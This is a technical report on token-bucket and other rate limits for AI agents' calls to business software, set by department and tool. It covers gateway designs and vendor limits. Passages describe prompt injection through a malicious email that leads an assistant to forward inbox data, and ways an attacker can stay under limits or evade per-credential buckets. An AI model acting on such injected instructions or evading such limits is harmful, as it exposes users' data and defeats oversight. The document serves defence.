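# Token-bucket limits, by department and by tool, on AI agents' calls to business software

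## How a token bucket limits an agent's tool calls

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. Companies let agents act in the business software their staff already use, such as Salesforce for customer records, Slack for messages, Jira for work tickets, and email. The agent uses each product's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests, and each request to read or change something counts as one tool call. A token bucket limits how many calls get through in a given time. Network engineers were already using token buckets to describe and limit data traffic in the 1990s, cloud companies use them to limit requests to their own APIs, and companies that run agents now apply them to tool calls.

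Suppose a sales department has an agent that updates a customer's record after each sales conversation and then emails the customer a follow-up. One day it starts quoting a discount that expired last month. A salesperson making the same mistake by hand, at one email every five minutes, would have sent 12 wrong emails by the time a colleague noticed an hour later. An agent that makes one call a second, an assumed but plausible speed, makes 3,600 calls in that hour. If half of them are emails, it sends the wrong price to 1,800 customers, 150 times as many as the salesperson.

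A limit on calls can reduce the 1,800 by an amount that can be calculated, but it cannot correct the discount. The limiter usually sits in a gateway, a server that checks each agent's call before passing it to the business software. Agents often reach the gateway over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

### The algorithm and its bound

A token bucket holds permits, called tokens, for an agent's tool calls. Tokens are added at a steady rate until the bucket is full. Each tool call removes one, and no call goes through while the bucket is empty. "Token" also means a unit of text that a language model processes, but a tool call uses one permit however much text it carries. Both kinds of token can appear in one system. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on models in use, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models,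 limits its customers with a token bucket that meters both requests per minute and text tokens per minute.

Two numbers define a bucket. The capacity, *b*, is the most tokens it can hold, and the refill rate, *r*, is the number it regains per unit of time. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, calls them the burst rate and the sustained rate, which is a fair description of what each one controls. Each time a call arrives, the limiter does the following:

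1. It sets tokens = min(*b*, tokens + *r* × elapsed time), where the elapsed time runs from the previous update, and stores the new time.
2. If the tokens cover the call's cost (normally 1), it subtracts the cost and passes the call on.
3. If they do not, it leaves the token count alone and refuses or delays the call.

The limiter stores two numbers per bucket, the token count and the time of the last update. It calculates the refill only when a call comes in, so no background process has to add tokens. The min(*b*, …) caps the count, so an agent that sits idle over a weekend starts Monday with *b* tokens instead of two days' worth.

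Fractions of a token count towards the next whole one. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook on networks, gives the example of a full bucket of four tokens that regains one every three milliseconds and receives one packet of data per millisecond. The bucket holds 4 tokens before the first packet, 3⅓ before the second, then 2⅔, 2 and 1⅓, so five packets pass. The sixth fails because the bucket holds only ⅔ of a token when it arrives. A failed packet removes no tokens, so repeated attempts don't delay when the next packet can pass.

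When the bucket has too few tokens for a call, the limiter can drop the call, which network engineers call policing, or hold it until there are enough tokens, which they call shaping. Dropping is simpler, because delayed calls need somewhere to wait and a procedure for releasing them. A web service that refuses a call normally returns a 429 response, the standard reply for too many requests. Refusal is also preferable for agents, at least for calls that change something, because delayed calls can still run after someone stops the agent. If an agent has queued mistaken emails, for example, they will keep going out unless that person also clears the queue. The textbook chapter also describes a softer option, in which the excess passes but is marked, though for tool calls this would only raise an alarm without limiting the calls.

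The cost need not be 1. AWS recommends the plain version to people who build services, with one token for one request, but a single call can do very unequal amounts of work: one email call may address one customer or five hundred. Amazon has the same problem with EC2, its service for renting servers. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* lists a second set of buckets that limit resources as well as requests. The resource buckets for launching and for terminating servers each hold 1,000 tokens, but the one for terminating refills ten times as fast. A company worried about its agents would probably want the opposite slant, with deletions dearer than additions. (If any single call costs more than *b*, it can never pass, which may be a mistake in the configuration or may be the intention.)

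The useful property of all this is a hard ceiling. Start a clock at any moment. The bucket then holds at most *b* tokens. During the next *t* seconds it gains at most *r* × *t*, and less if it is full for part of that time, because a full bucket gains nothing. Every one-token call that passes removes a token, and the count never goes below zero. So the number of calls that pass in those *t* seconds is at most

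*b* + *r* × *t*.

*Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard, had the same rule for bytes instead of calls. It required that the data sent stay within this sum "over all time periods". The ceiling therefore holds for the hour from 10:37 to 11:37 as well as the hour from 10:00 to 11:00, so nobody can get around it by choosing when to start.

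In this example, the sales agent's email bucket has *b* = 20 and regains one token every 30 seconds, or 120 an hour. The bucket is full when the agent goes wrong and tries to make one call a second.

| Time since the first wrong call | Calls attempted | Most calls that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 22 |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 40 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 140 |
| 8 hours | 28,800 | 980 |
| 24 hours | 86,400 | 2,900 |

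The quota blocks nothing for the first twenty seconds, so twenty wrong calls go through as fast as the agent makes them. A faster agent could send all twenty at once. After that, one call passes every 30 seconds. The total after an hour is 140 calls, 96 percent fewer than the 3,600 the agent would have made without the quota, but after a full day the agent has still sent 2,900 wrong emails.

The damage therefore depends on the stop time, *T*, which is the time from an agent's first wrong action to the moment it is halted. If each call uses one token, the agent can take at most *b* + *r* × *T* wrong actions. In the example, the capacity and the refill contribute equally when *T* is ten minutes (20 calls each). If somebody halts the agent sooner, most of the damage comes from the capacity, and lowering the refill rate would hardly help. If halting it takes hours, the capacity adds very little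 to the total. A company should choose the two numbers based on its normal traffic as well as the damage it fears, but no choice of *r* makes up for a *T* of several days.

The proof assumes in practice that the limiter checks and subtracts in a single step. Suppose one token is left and two agents call at the same instant through two different servers. If both servers read "1" before either writes "0", both calls pass. With many agents working in parallel, this could happen often enough to matter. Desgats gave this problem as one of the reasons for not using this kind of limiter at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*. The data store that Cloudflare's servers shared had no practical way to do the several operations as one.

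### Fixed windows, leaky buckets and total caps

The most obvious way to limit calls is a fixed window, which is simpler than a token bucket. It counts calls, refuses any after the 120th, and resets the count to zero on the hour. It allows the same long-run rate as a bucket that gains one token every 30 seconds.

A fixed-window counter is weak around the reset. Under a limit of 120 calls an hour, an agent that starts looping at 10:58, at one call a second, gets 120 calls through by 11:00, when the counter returns to zero, and another 120 by 11:02. The bucket of 20 would have passed 28 calls in those four minutes. A quicker agent could make all 240 calls in seconds. Twice the limit is the general worst case, according to *Fixed window, sliding window, or token bucket?* (atharva, 2026), written for Appwrite, a software company that offers all three limiters. Scrimba's programming tutorial *Fixed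 window counters* reports measuring 200 requests passing a fixed limit of 100 when the sender straddled the boundary. A looping agent would do this only by chance, but an attacker can do it on purpose, and the tutorial notes that the window's length is easy to infer by watching when the resets happen.

Someone who only wants to hold down a monthly bill could use either a fixed window or a token bucket. The fixed window needs one counter and one timestamp, and over a calendar day it passes at most 2,880 calls, against 2,900 for the bucket. The bucket's protection against bursts comes from a capacity that is small next to the hourly refill, so a company that sets the capacity to an hour's worth of calls mostly loses that protection. With *b* = 120 and a refill of 120 an hour, the bucket too passes 240 calls in the first hour, 120 of them in a burst at the start.

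Cloudflare addressed the reset problem with a sliding window, which estimates the current rate from two neighbouring counters. In Desgats's example, the limit is 50 requests a minute, and a client made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit. The method assumes that requests came evenly through the previous minute, which they often don't, but in an analysis of 400 million requests Cloudflare found that it wrongly allowed or limited only 0.003 percent. In Scrimba's boundary test, a sliding counter let 101 requests through, compared with 200 for the fixed window. A sliding window prevents this doubling at the reset but not bursts, so an agent limited to 120 calls an hour can still make all 120 in the first two minutes.

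The name "leaky bucket" is confusing because engineers use it for two different limiters. In one, each call adds water to a bucket that leaks at a constant rate, and a call that would make it overflow fails. The empty space in this bucket is equivalent to the tokens in a token bucket, so with the same size and rate, both limiters pass exactly the same calls. The limiter Desgats calls a leaky bucket works this way. In the other version, calls wait in the bucket and leave at a fixed rate. At one call every 30 seconds, twenty record updates that a token bucket would pass at once would take about ten minutes. That might suit a nightly batch job, but it would be maddening for a salesperson waiting for an agent to finish with one customer. It also brings back the problem of calls still waiting in the queue after the agent has stopped.

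All of these limiters keep issuing permits for as long as the agent keeps calling, which is harmless in network traffic but awkward here. If the sales agent goes wrong at 19:00 on a Friday and nobody looks until 09:00 on Monday, the stop time is 62 hours and the example bucket passes up to 7,460 calls. A total cap deals with this case by setting a fixed maximum number of calls per task or per day, which does not refill within that period. Adding a cap of 500 a day to the bucket allows at most 2,000 calls over the same weekend, because it spans four calendar days. A cap of 400 for the whole task allows at most 400.

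Caps on tool calls vary widely in published work on agents. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, used a gateway that allowed at most 400 tool calls and 100 language-model calls per run of a task. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), on attacks that run up the victim's bill, tested total caps of 10, 15 and 30 tool calls in its strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The highest of these caps is forty times the lowest, so neither is much of a guide for a company that has not counted its own calls.

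Microsoft's *Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a tutorial on writing policies for agents, recommends using a cap on tool calls and a token bucket together in production, with the cap as a safety net and the bucket for smooth throughput. Its demonstration bucket holds three tokens and regains one a second. Three requests pass at once, and the fourth fails with a message to retry in one second. The demonstration cap is also three, but the fourth request fails without a suggested retry time. The cap is set by a line in the policy file called `max_tool_calls`. Microsoft warns that the software that evaluates the policy does not enforce this cap, so the line has no effect unless the application of the company using the policy reads the number and counts the calls.

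A cap per task also fails to limit the total calls across repeated runs. If a faulty scheduler starts the same bad task every ten minutes, each run gets a new allowance of 400 calls. A bucket shared by all the runs limits the total because it doesn't reset when a new run starts.

### One bucket for each department and tool

Which calls share a bucket matters as much as the bucket's size. In this report, each pair of department and tool has its own bucket, though a company could instead give every agent its own bucket or use one bucket for all calls to Salesforce. A pair's quota consists of the capacity and refill rate the company sets for it, along with any total cap the company adds.

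Limiting calls by both department and tool takes little more in software than a longer label on each bucket. The gateway keeps a separate bucket for each pair, such as "sales, email", "sales, Salesforce" or "finance, email", and a call draws only on the bucket that matches the agent's department and the tool. Three departments and four tools therefore need twelve buckets. Amazon EC2 has a split similar to the one by tool, with a separate bucket for each type of request. According to AWS, a customer who sends more than 100 `DescribeHosts` requests in a second has the excess refused, while other types of request are unaffected. The split by department has a precedent in AWS's guidance on agents that serve several customers from shared infrastructure, since a department is in roughly the same position as one of those customers. AWS recommends a separate limit per customer at each shared layer,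 including tools.

Each department has a separate bucket for each tool, so emptying one bucket doesn't block other departments or the department's other tools. When the sales agents empty their email bucket, finance can still send invoices, and the sales agents can still read Salesforce. However, agents that share a bucket aren't protected from one another. If ten sales agents share the email bucket and one is looping, it will take nearly every token as it arrives, and the other nine will have valid calls refused.

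Tokens that one department leaves unused do not pass to another. The textbook chapter treats this as the main practical difference between a token bucket and fair queuing, which gives an idle sender's share to busy senders. A security team would want this restriction on agents, even though it can look wasteful in a network. With fair queuing, a sales agent that started looping at three in the morning, when other departments were idle, could use the whole company's allowance.

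The limits of separate buckets add up. According to the textbook chapter, *N* streams that each keep to capacity *b* and rate *r* together keep to capacity *N* × *b* and rate *N* × *r*. An agent with access to four tools, each with the example quota, can therefore make 80 calls at once and 560 in the first hour. The chapter notes that the full combined burst occurs only if all the streams burst at the same moment, which is unlikely for independent senders on a network. That assumption of independence does not apply to one faulty agent calling all four tools. To limit the total, a company would need another bucket, or a total cap, across all of a department's tools.

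### What the limit is for

Agents go wrong in two broad ways, and the arithmetic means something different for each. A runaway agent keeps acting wrongly with no attacker involved. Examples include the sales agent with the expired discount and the agent in Microsoft's tutorial that calls a search API 10,000 times in a loop. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. With a compromised agent, an attacker controls some or all of its actions or credentials. One common route is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as an incoming email, are meant to make it act for the attacker.

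OWASP is a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists two common triggers of damaging actions, a model that makes mistakes because of a badly written prompt or poor performance, and a model that an attacker has manipulated. To prevent the damage, the text recommends giving the agent only the functions and permissions it needs, requiring a human to approve high-impact actions, and having the downstream system, rather than the model, decide what is authorised.

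Rate limiting is not among them. OWASP puts it in a separate short list, next to logging and monitoring, of options that "will not prevent Excessive Agency, but can limit the level of damage caused". The reasoning is that fewer undesirable actions in a given period leave a better chance of discovering them before the damage becomes significant. That is *b* + *r* × *T* in words, and it explains why monitoring stands beside rate limiting in the list. The bucket fixes *b* and *r*. Only somebody who notices can fix *T*. (The label "LLM06" needs its year. In the 2026 edition excessive agency has moved up to third place and the sixth entry is unbounded consumption, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.)

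With a runaway agent, the bound is usually a decent measure of harm because one wrong call is much like the next. Cutting 3,600 wrong emails to 140 reduces the harm by about the same proportion. The bound is a weaker measure with a compromised agent, because the attacker has some say in which calls it makes and can start with the most valuable. The attacker may also be able to keep the agent just below the refill rate, so that the limiter never refuses a call and no 429 response appears in the logs to alert anyone.

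An attack can succeed with very few calls, as an example from OWASP shows. An assistant has access to a person's mailbox to summarise incoming messages, but the software that connects it can also send mail. A malicious email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. OWASP recommends avoiding this by connecting the assistant through software that can only read mail, giving it a read-only login, or having the user press "send" on every message. It lists rate limiting on the sending interface after those three, as a way to reduce the damage. If everything the attacker wants fits into one message, even a bucket that holds one token will let it through.

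## How agent gateways apply limits by department and tool

A bucket for "sales, email" is useful only if the gateway can tell which calls come from the sales department. When the sales agent asks to send an email, its request contains a credential, the name of the function it wants to use, and the text of the message. The gateway then does the following:

1. It verifies the credential, and refuses the call if the credential is invalid.
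2. It works out the department from the credential.
3. It finds every bucket that applies to the call.
4. It takes a token from each of those buckets. If any of them is empty, it takes none and returns a 429 response.
5. It forwards the call to the email system and logs it.

Real gateways depart from this sequence in several places, and some of the departures change how many wrong calls can get through.

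### Working out the department

The credential is often a JSON Web Token, a short signed record of who the caller is. This is a third meaning of "token", unrelated to the permits in a bucket. The record's fields, called claims, can include the groups a person belongs to. *Everything is Under Control*, by the developer mgbec, describes a test setup on AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. In this setup, AgentCore's gateway first checks the credential's signature, expiry, issuer and intended audience.

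The signature matters because the agent can write anything in the rest of the request. If the gateway read the department from a field that the agent fills in, a compromised agent could empty the sales bucket, then claim to be in finance, and then in legal. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for gateways between agents and business applications, sets an equivalent rule for customer organisations. The server must establish from its own records which organisation a call belongs to, and must not trust an identifier that the caller supplies.

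PayPal applies the same rule inside one company. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes its gateway for calls to language models, which is built on the open-source proxy Envoy. An internal platform that acts for an employee gets a signed credential naming that employee, and can attach labels such as the name of a workflow. The labels are "attribution, never authority", so they appear in the accounts but can't raise anyone's limit. The gateway finds the employee's place in the company by following the chain of managers upwards in the staff directory, so an employee who changes department comes under the new department's limits without anyone editing a rule.

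Whether a department's limits apply also depends on how the agent logs in. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* describes two cases. If the agent exchanges the user's credential for one that still names the user, the user's limits apply to everything the agent does. If it logs in as itself, its calls no longer carry the user's claims, including the department. According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, AgentCore lets a call proceed if it cannot resolve one of the values it groups calls by, so the department's quota would not apply to an agent with its own login and no department in its credential. This gap matters because agents with their own logins often run overnight with nobody watching, so they are likely to have the longest stop times. AWS recommends a further limit based on a claim that identifies the agent. A company could also have its login system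 write the department into the agent's own credential.

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft in which every agent operation carries the identities of the user and the agent, along with context such as the incident that triggered it. The agent can do only what both are allowed to do. This gives a gateway all the information it needs to group calls, but the user must have an active session, which the paper lists as a problem for incidents outside working hours.

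People who belong to two departments cause a smaller problem. In AWS's example the role claim is a list, and every distinct list needs its own entry in the limits. Someone whose list reads "Sales, Marketing" gets a third bucket, separate from the sales and marketing buckets. If many employees have mixed lists, the company has far more buckets than departments, and the total number of calls it allows rises accordingly. A claim with a single value, such as the employee's home department, avoids this.

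### Taking from several buckets at once

One email may count against the "sales, email" bucket, a bucket for the individual agent, and a bucket for the whole sales department. In AgentCore, a call can go through only if every limit that applies to it has room.

In the fourth step, the gateway takes no tokens when it refuses a call, so that refused calls don't drain the other buckets. Suppose the sales department has a bucket of 60 tokens across all its tools, which regains one token every ten seconds. The email bucket is empty, and a looping agent tries to send one email a second. If a gateway subtracted from the department's bucket before checking the email bucket, the department would lose a net nine tokens every ten seconds on emails that were never sent. After about 67 seconds, the sales agents could no longer read Salesforce either. A correct gateway checks all the buckets and, in the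 same operation, subtracts from all of them or none.

Even without that operation, the order of checks can prevent most of this damage. According to AWS, AgentCore starts with the limits that cover the narrowest groups of calls and stops at the first refusal. A call that exceeds the sales department's email limit is therefore never checked against the department's wider limit.

Designers disagree about whether to apply the limit before or after the permission check. AgentCore applies its limits first, so a call the agent isn't permitted to make still uses a token. AWS suggests setting a rate of zero for groups that would be refused anyway. mgbec wrote a separate limiter that runs after the permission check, since there is little point in counting a call that will fail regardless. Zhu and colleagues put the limit after the credential and network address checks but before the permission check,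 to slow down someone who has stolen a key and is trying tools to see which ones it gives access to.

The ceiling of *b* + *r* × *T* wrong actions holds whether the gateway checks the quota before or after permissions, since no call gets through without a token. But if forbidden attempts use up tokens, one agent that keeps trying a forbidden function can block valid calls from other agents in the department. A sensible arrangement would be to apply a loose limit on each credential's attempts before the permission check and the department's quota after it.

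Wherever the limit sits, it must apply before a request has any effect. Zhu and colleagues require the server to apply it before running any tool code and before creating any record of the request. The second requirement matters because OpenPort by default turns each change an agent requests into a draft for a person to approve. Without it, an agent stuck in a loop could leave the reviewer with several thousand drafts, even if none of the changes took effect.

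### What current products can group

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit supplies a limiter for developers to build into their own applications. Its `TokenBucket` class takes a capacity and a refill rate. The application calls `consume()` before each tool call and, after a refusal, can call `time_until_available()` to find out how long to wait. To set limits by department and tool, developers would have to create a bucket for each department-tool pair and make sure every agent uses the right one. The `max_tool_calls` cap needs even more care because Microsoft's sample code counts the calls in an ordinary variable, which resets to zero when the program restarts.

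AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) argues for putting such controls in shared infrastructure rather than in application code, where each team implements them differently. AWS sells this infrastructure, but the argument is good. When an agent goes wrong, a limit inside its own program depends on the work of the same team that built the faulty agent. The problem is worse if the agent is compromised, because an attacker who controls the program also controls the limit's counter.

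Commercial gateways keep the counter outside the agent. Like AWS, Databricks (in *Apply rate limits to model and MCP services*) and Workato (in *MCP Gateway*) explain which calls can share a limit.

| Gateway | What a limit can apply to | One pool for each department and tool? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore | Combinations of connected system, single function, model, and caller's identity or claims | Yes |
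| Databricks | A whole service, each user, a named user, or a group | Yes, for up to five groups per service |
| Workato | All calls to one MCP server | Only if each department has its own server |

AgentCore comes closest to having one bucket for each pair of department and tool. AWS's grouping keys include `targetName`, which identifies a whole connected system such as email, and `toolName`, which identifies a single function within that system, such as sending a message. Grouping by department and `targetName` gives the "sales, email" bucket. Grouping by department and `toolName` gives sending and searching separate buckets, which may be better because a company can limit sending strictly without slowing down searches.

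AgentCore gives the administrator less control over the numbers. According to AWS's *Rate limit metrics*, request limits can be set per second or per minute but not per day, so a total cap has to be enforced elsewhere. The example email quota would be two calls a minute. In AWS's examples, each entry has a rate and a period but no field for capacity, so the administrator can set the rate *r* but not the capacity *b*.

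Kamino (2026), in *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway*, tested a limit of two requests a minute and found that 14 requests in a row went through after a period without any calls. In another run, the response to a refused request gave a wait time of 30 seconds, which fits a bucket that regains one token every 30 seconds. Kamino concluded that the gateway works like a token bucket and had saved up tokens while idle. Several copies of the limiter with separate buckets could produce the same result, and the test doesn't rule that out. Either way, an administrator who expected at most two requests in the first minute would have been wrong by a factor of seven. A company should measure the burst on its own gateway before relying on a limit.

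Setting the rate to zero blocks all matching calls. Someone who notices the wrong discount can therefore stop the sales department's emails without affecting its access to Salesforce. AWS says a change can take up to 30 seconds to take effect, so some emails may still go out during that time.

Databricks lets a department share one limit, since all members of a group draw on the group's limit. However, a limit for a named user or for a piece of software with its own login takes precedence over the group's. Suppose the sales group may make 60 calls a minute, and an administrator restricts one agent to 10. As Databricks describes the rules, the agent is then subject to its own limit instead of the group's, so the department can make 70 calls a minute. Databricks refuses calls from a user in several groups only after the user exceeds every group's limit, so adding someone to a second group with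 a looser limit lets them make more calls. Each service can have at most five group limits, too few for a company with six departments to give each its own. Databricks also offers a limit on the whole service, which still caps total calls.

Workato enforces no limits on an MCP server by default. An administrator can add a rate limit and a usage quota, both of which count all users' calls together. The documentation's examples are 5,000 calls an hour and 1,000,000 a month. The monthly quota effectively caps total calls, but a loop running constantly at the hourly limit would take 200 hours to reach it. Workato's user groups control who can reach a server or a tool, while the traffic limits apply to the server as a whole. To set limits by department and tool, a company could give each department a separate server for each tool and admit only that department's group.

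### Splitting a bucket multiplies the limit

The limits of separate buckets add up across agents just as they do across tools. If each agent has its own bucket, *n* agents can make *n* × (*b* + *r* × *t*) calls in time *t*, compared with *b* + *r* × *t* in total if they share one. With the example email quota, ten sales agents can send 1,400 emails in the first hour from separate buckets and 140 from a shared one.

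If only one agent goes wrong, both arrangements have a ceiling of 140, but separate buckets are better because the other nine agents can keep working. The ceilings differ when all ten go wrong together, which is a realistic possibility. For example, an out-of-date price list could lead the sales agent to quote an expired discount, and the other nine agents probably use the same list.

Dividing the quota by ten gives each agent two tokens and a refill of 12 an hour. This compromise preserves the total of 140, but a busy agent can't draw on an idle agent's unused tokens, so a salesperson would soon run into the limit on a busy morning.

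A shared limit works better when each agent also has its own limit. In an AWS example, a whole role can make 100 requests a minute and each person in it can make 20, and a call must pass both limits. The sales department could keep its shared email bucket of 20 tokens, refilled at 120 an hour, and add a bucket for each agent with 5 tokens, refilled at 30 an hour. One runaway agent could then send at most 35 emails in the first hour, and all ten agents together could still send at most 140.

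The phrase "a limit for the sales department" can describe either arrangement, and the PayPal gateway contains both. Administrators there can set spending caps for their own business unit, but Sasidharan and colleagues explain that these caps apply to each person in it. If a unit has 500 people and a cap of $200 a month, it can spend $100,000, and every new hire adds another $200. PayPal's workflow budget works the other way. The system writes it into the signed credential, and it caps what a workflow can spend across all of its users, on top of their personal limits. A department's quota for tool calls should work like the workflow budget if its purpose is to limit the damage from a shared fault. (PayPal's gateway applies these rules to model calls. The company is still working on extending it to tool calls, which a separate system governs for now.)

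Limits for each person or agent are common, probably because they are the natural way to stop one user from crowding out another. mgbec allows each engineer 50 calls an hour and each member of the marketing staff 20, so a marketing department of thirty could make 600 calls an hour. The Microsoft system that Malik and colleagues describe has quotas for each agent and tool, which don't cap a department's total either.

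In some designs *n* isn't fixed. OpenPort requires at least a limit for each combination of credential and network address. Zhu and colleagues' published working version uses a fixed window of 240 requests a minute and starts a new count for each new address. Someone who has stolen one key and can send requests from 50 addresses therefore gets 12,000 requests a minute. The specification recommends, but does not require, further quotas by application, by customer organisation and by tool. Any of these would prevent this, provided it does not also count each address separately. A list of permitted addresses, which is also optional, would prevent it too.

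AWS also warns against grouping calls by a claim that is different in every credential, such as the credential's serial number. Each new credential would then come with a full bucket, so an agent that logged in again before every call would never reach the limit.

### Separate counts, simultaneous calls and outages

A busy company runs several copies of its gateway, and the limit multiplies across them too. If *m* copies each keep their own "sales, email" bucket, the actual limit is *m* × (*b* + *r* × *t*). Four copies would allow 560 emails in the first hour. Many systems also start more copies as traffic grows, so a loop that makes enough calls could raise its own limit.

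The usual remedy is to keep the count in a database that all the copies share. mgbec keeps the counts in DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases. After one test used up the marketing quota, a second test in the same hour failed at once because the old count was still there. That is annoying when testing but desirable in production, since restarting an agent doesn't give it a new allowance. The drawback of a shared count is that every call has to wait for the database, which must also be able to check and subtract in a single step.

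Databricks chose speed over exactness in enforcing limits. According to its documentation, copies of a service enforce limits independently, and the system records a call only after sending the response, so several simultaneous calls can all pass before the system counts any of them. It then rejects later calls until capacity recovers, and over a longer period the average returns to the configured rate.

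The size of the overshoot depends on how many calls are in progress. If ten agents each start one call a second and responses take three seconds, about 30 calls are in progress at any time. Thirty extra calls hardly matter under a limit of 5,000 searches an hour, but they exceed the capacity of the example email bucket. A gateway can reduce the overshoot by capping the number of calls in progress, which AgentCore offers as a separate limit.

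The gateway can also avoid the delay altogether for tool calls, because each call is known in advance to use one token. AWS states that AgentCore checks request limits before it forwards a call. The gateway can't do the same for text processed by a language model, because the length of the answer isn't known beforehand. It estimates the input and corrects the count afterwards. With a limit of 300 text tokens a minute, Kamino got three calls of about 210 tokens each through before the first refusal.

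The gateway also needs a rule for when the count is unavailable. It can let calls through (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed). AgentCore's rate limits fail open, and AWS tells customers "do not rely solely on rate limits as a security boundary". PayPal's gateway refuses requests when the service that makes its control decisions is down or when the gateway cannot evaluate an active spending rule. Sasidharan and colleagues let traffic continue during a failure only if the failed part is the one that collects statistics.

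Failing open makes sense for a public website, where refusing every customer during a limiter outage would be worse than serving a few too many requests. For agent calls that change records or send emails, refusing is the better default. If the gateway failed open during a ten-minute outage, the looping sales agent, at one call a second, would make 600 calls, more than four times what the bucket allows in the first hour. Only the email system's own limits would apply. If the gateway fails closed, the agents stop for ten minutes and the salespeople can still send emails themselves. Searches and other reads can usually continue, unless the data is so sensitive that copying it is the main worry.

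A gateway can also fall back on local buckets while the shared count is down. If each of four gateway copies has a local bucket of 5 tokens that refills at 30 an hour, together they have the same capacity and refill rate as the shared bucket. If the local buckets start empty, an outage adds at most 20 calls to the usual ceiling, because the shared bucket may have refilled by the time it comes back. Some valid calls will fail when traffic is uneven across the copies, but the agents can keep working.

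## The request limits of business software and how departments share them

Most business software has its own request limits. Vendors set them mainly to protect servers that many customers share. Westerman (2024) gives this as Salesforce's reason in *API Limits and Monitoring Your API Usage*. Atlassian, the maker of Jira, warns that one app could otherwise slow its platform for everyone. GitHub, where developers store and review code, uses limits to keep the site available and help prevent abuse, according to its *Rate limits for the REST API*. Slack's *Rate limits* adds that apps that post too much disrupt people's conversations.

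Salesforce's limit treats an agent's call that writes a wrong price into a customer's record the same as one that writes the right price, because the wrong price puts no more load on its servers. If all of a company's departments share one allowance, a looping agent in sales can leave finance with no calls.

### What vendors count and who shares the limit

The table shows one main limit for each vendor. Microsoft sets separate limits for each service behind Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft 365, so the table uses the Outlook limit.

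| Product | Unit and amount | Period | Who shares it | Result of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 100,000 requests, plus more for each licence | Any 24 hours | The whole company | Tolerated at first, then a 403 error for every caller |
| Microsoft Graph (Outlook) | 10,000 requests | 10 minutes | One app's calls to one mailbox | 429 response |
| Slack | From 1 to over 100 requests, depending on the function | 1 minute | One app's calls to one function in one workspace | 429 response for that function only |
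| Jira | 65,000 points | Clock hour | One app, across all the customers who use it | 429 response, with some tolerance for brief spikes |
| GitHub | 5,000 requests, or 15,000 through some enterprise apps | 1 hour | One user and every program acting for that user | 403 or 429 response, and a possible ban for persisting |

Salesforce's limit is the one departments most need to divide, because it counts all their calls together. The limit is soft. Westerman explains that Salesforce still processes calls over the limit as long as it can do so safely, so that a "runaway process" doesn't immediately cut a customer off. If the calls keep increasing, Salesforce eventually blocks all of them, including those from the billing system.

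Suppose a company may make 150,000 calls in any 24 hours, and its older programs steadily use 60,000 of them. Ten sales agents looping at one call a second each would use the other 90,000 in two and a half hours. Each call counts toward the limit for 24 hours, so most of the allowance doesn't come back until the next day, even if someone stops the agents at once. A single agent looping at that speed makes 86,400 calls a day. With the older programs, the total is 146,400, so the loop could run for weeks without reaching the limit.

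Outlook's limit is even less likely to stop the sales agent. During the ten-minute outage, the agent makes 600 calls, 6 percent of what Microsoft allows one app to make to one mailbox in that time. Microsoft also counts calls to each mailbox separately, so an app with access to more mailboxes can make more calls.

Atlassian assigns each request points according to the work it involves, instead of counting all requests equally. Reading from Jira uses one point, plus one for each ticket or similar object returned and two for each user. Any change uses one point. Reading the membership of a group of eight people therefore uses 17 points, while deleting a ticket uses one. Like EC2's limits, this system does little to restrain deletions. GitHub has a second set of limits that better suits a company worried about its agents, because most changes use five points and most reads use one.

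Jira also has a token bucket for each customer and type of request. By default, the bucket for each type of deletion request refills at 50 tokens a second, or 180,000 an hour. A third limit allows 20 changes to any one ticket in two seconds and 100 in 30 seconds. It would catch an agent that keeps changing one ticket very quickly, but not one that changes a thousand tickets once each. According to Atlassian, it began enforcing the points system in March 2026, and the system doesn't cover programs that log in with an API token, a kind of password for programs. An agent that a company builds for itself may well log in that way, and then only the other two limits apply.

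On GitHub, an agent acting for an employee shares a request allowance with that employee's other programs. In GitHub's example, an app with a limit of 15,000 requests makes 10,000 for a user. The app can still make 5,000, but the user's own access tokens can make none, because their limit is 5,000 and the app's requests count toward it. GitHub also limits requests that create content to about 500 an hour, including actions people take on the website. An agent that logs in as an app installed by the company gets a separate hourly allowance of at least 5,000 requests. This can make it harder for a gateway to identify the agent's department, but it keeps the agent from using up an employee's allowance.

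Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) restricts two functions that read message history, with the stated aim of preventing unvetted apps from copying conversations in bulk. The restriction covers commercial apps that Slack hasn't approved for its Marketplace, if they were created or installed after 29 May 2025. Such an app can make one request a minute to each function and receive at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, copying 100,000 messages through one function takes more than four and a half days.

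Slack's restriction exempts a company's own internal apps, which can still make at least 50 requests a minute for up to 1,000 messages each. A compromised agent that the company had built for itself could therefore copy the same 100,000 messages in about two minutes. The restriction also exempts existing installations of outside apps, although an earlier version of Slack's notice set a date in March 2026 for including them. These exemptions depend on Slack classifying each app correctly. According to Slack's *Trouble with custom apps* (2025), a faulty check of app types caused Slack to refuse history requests from internal apps for about three hours on 26 September 2025.

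### Agents that used up their limits

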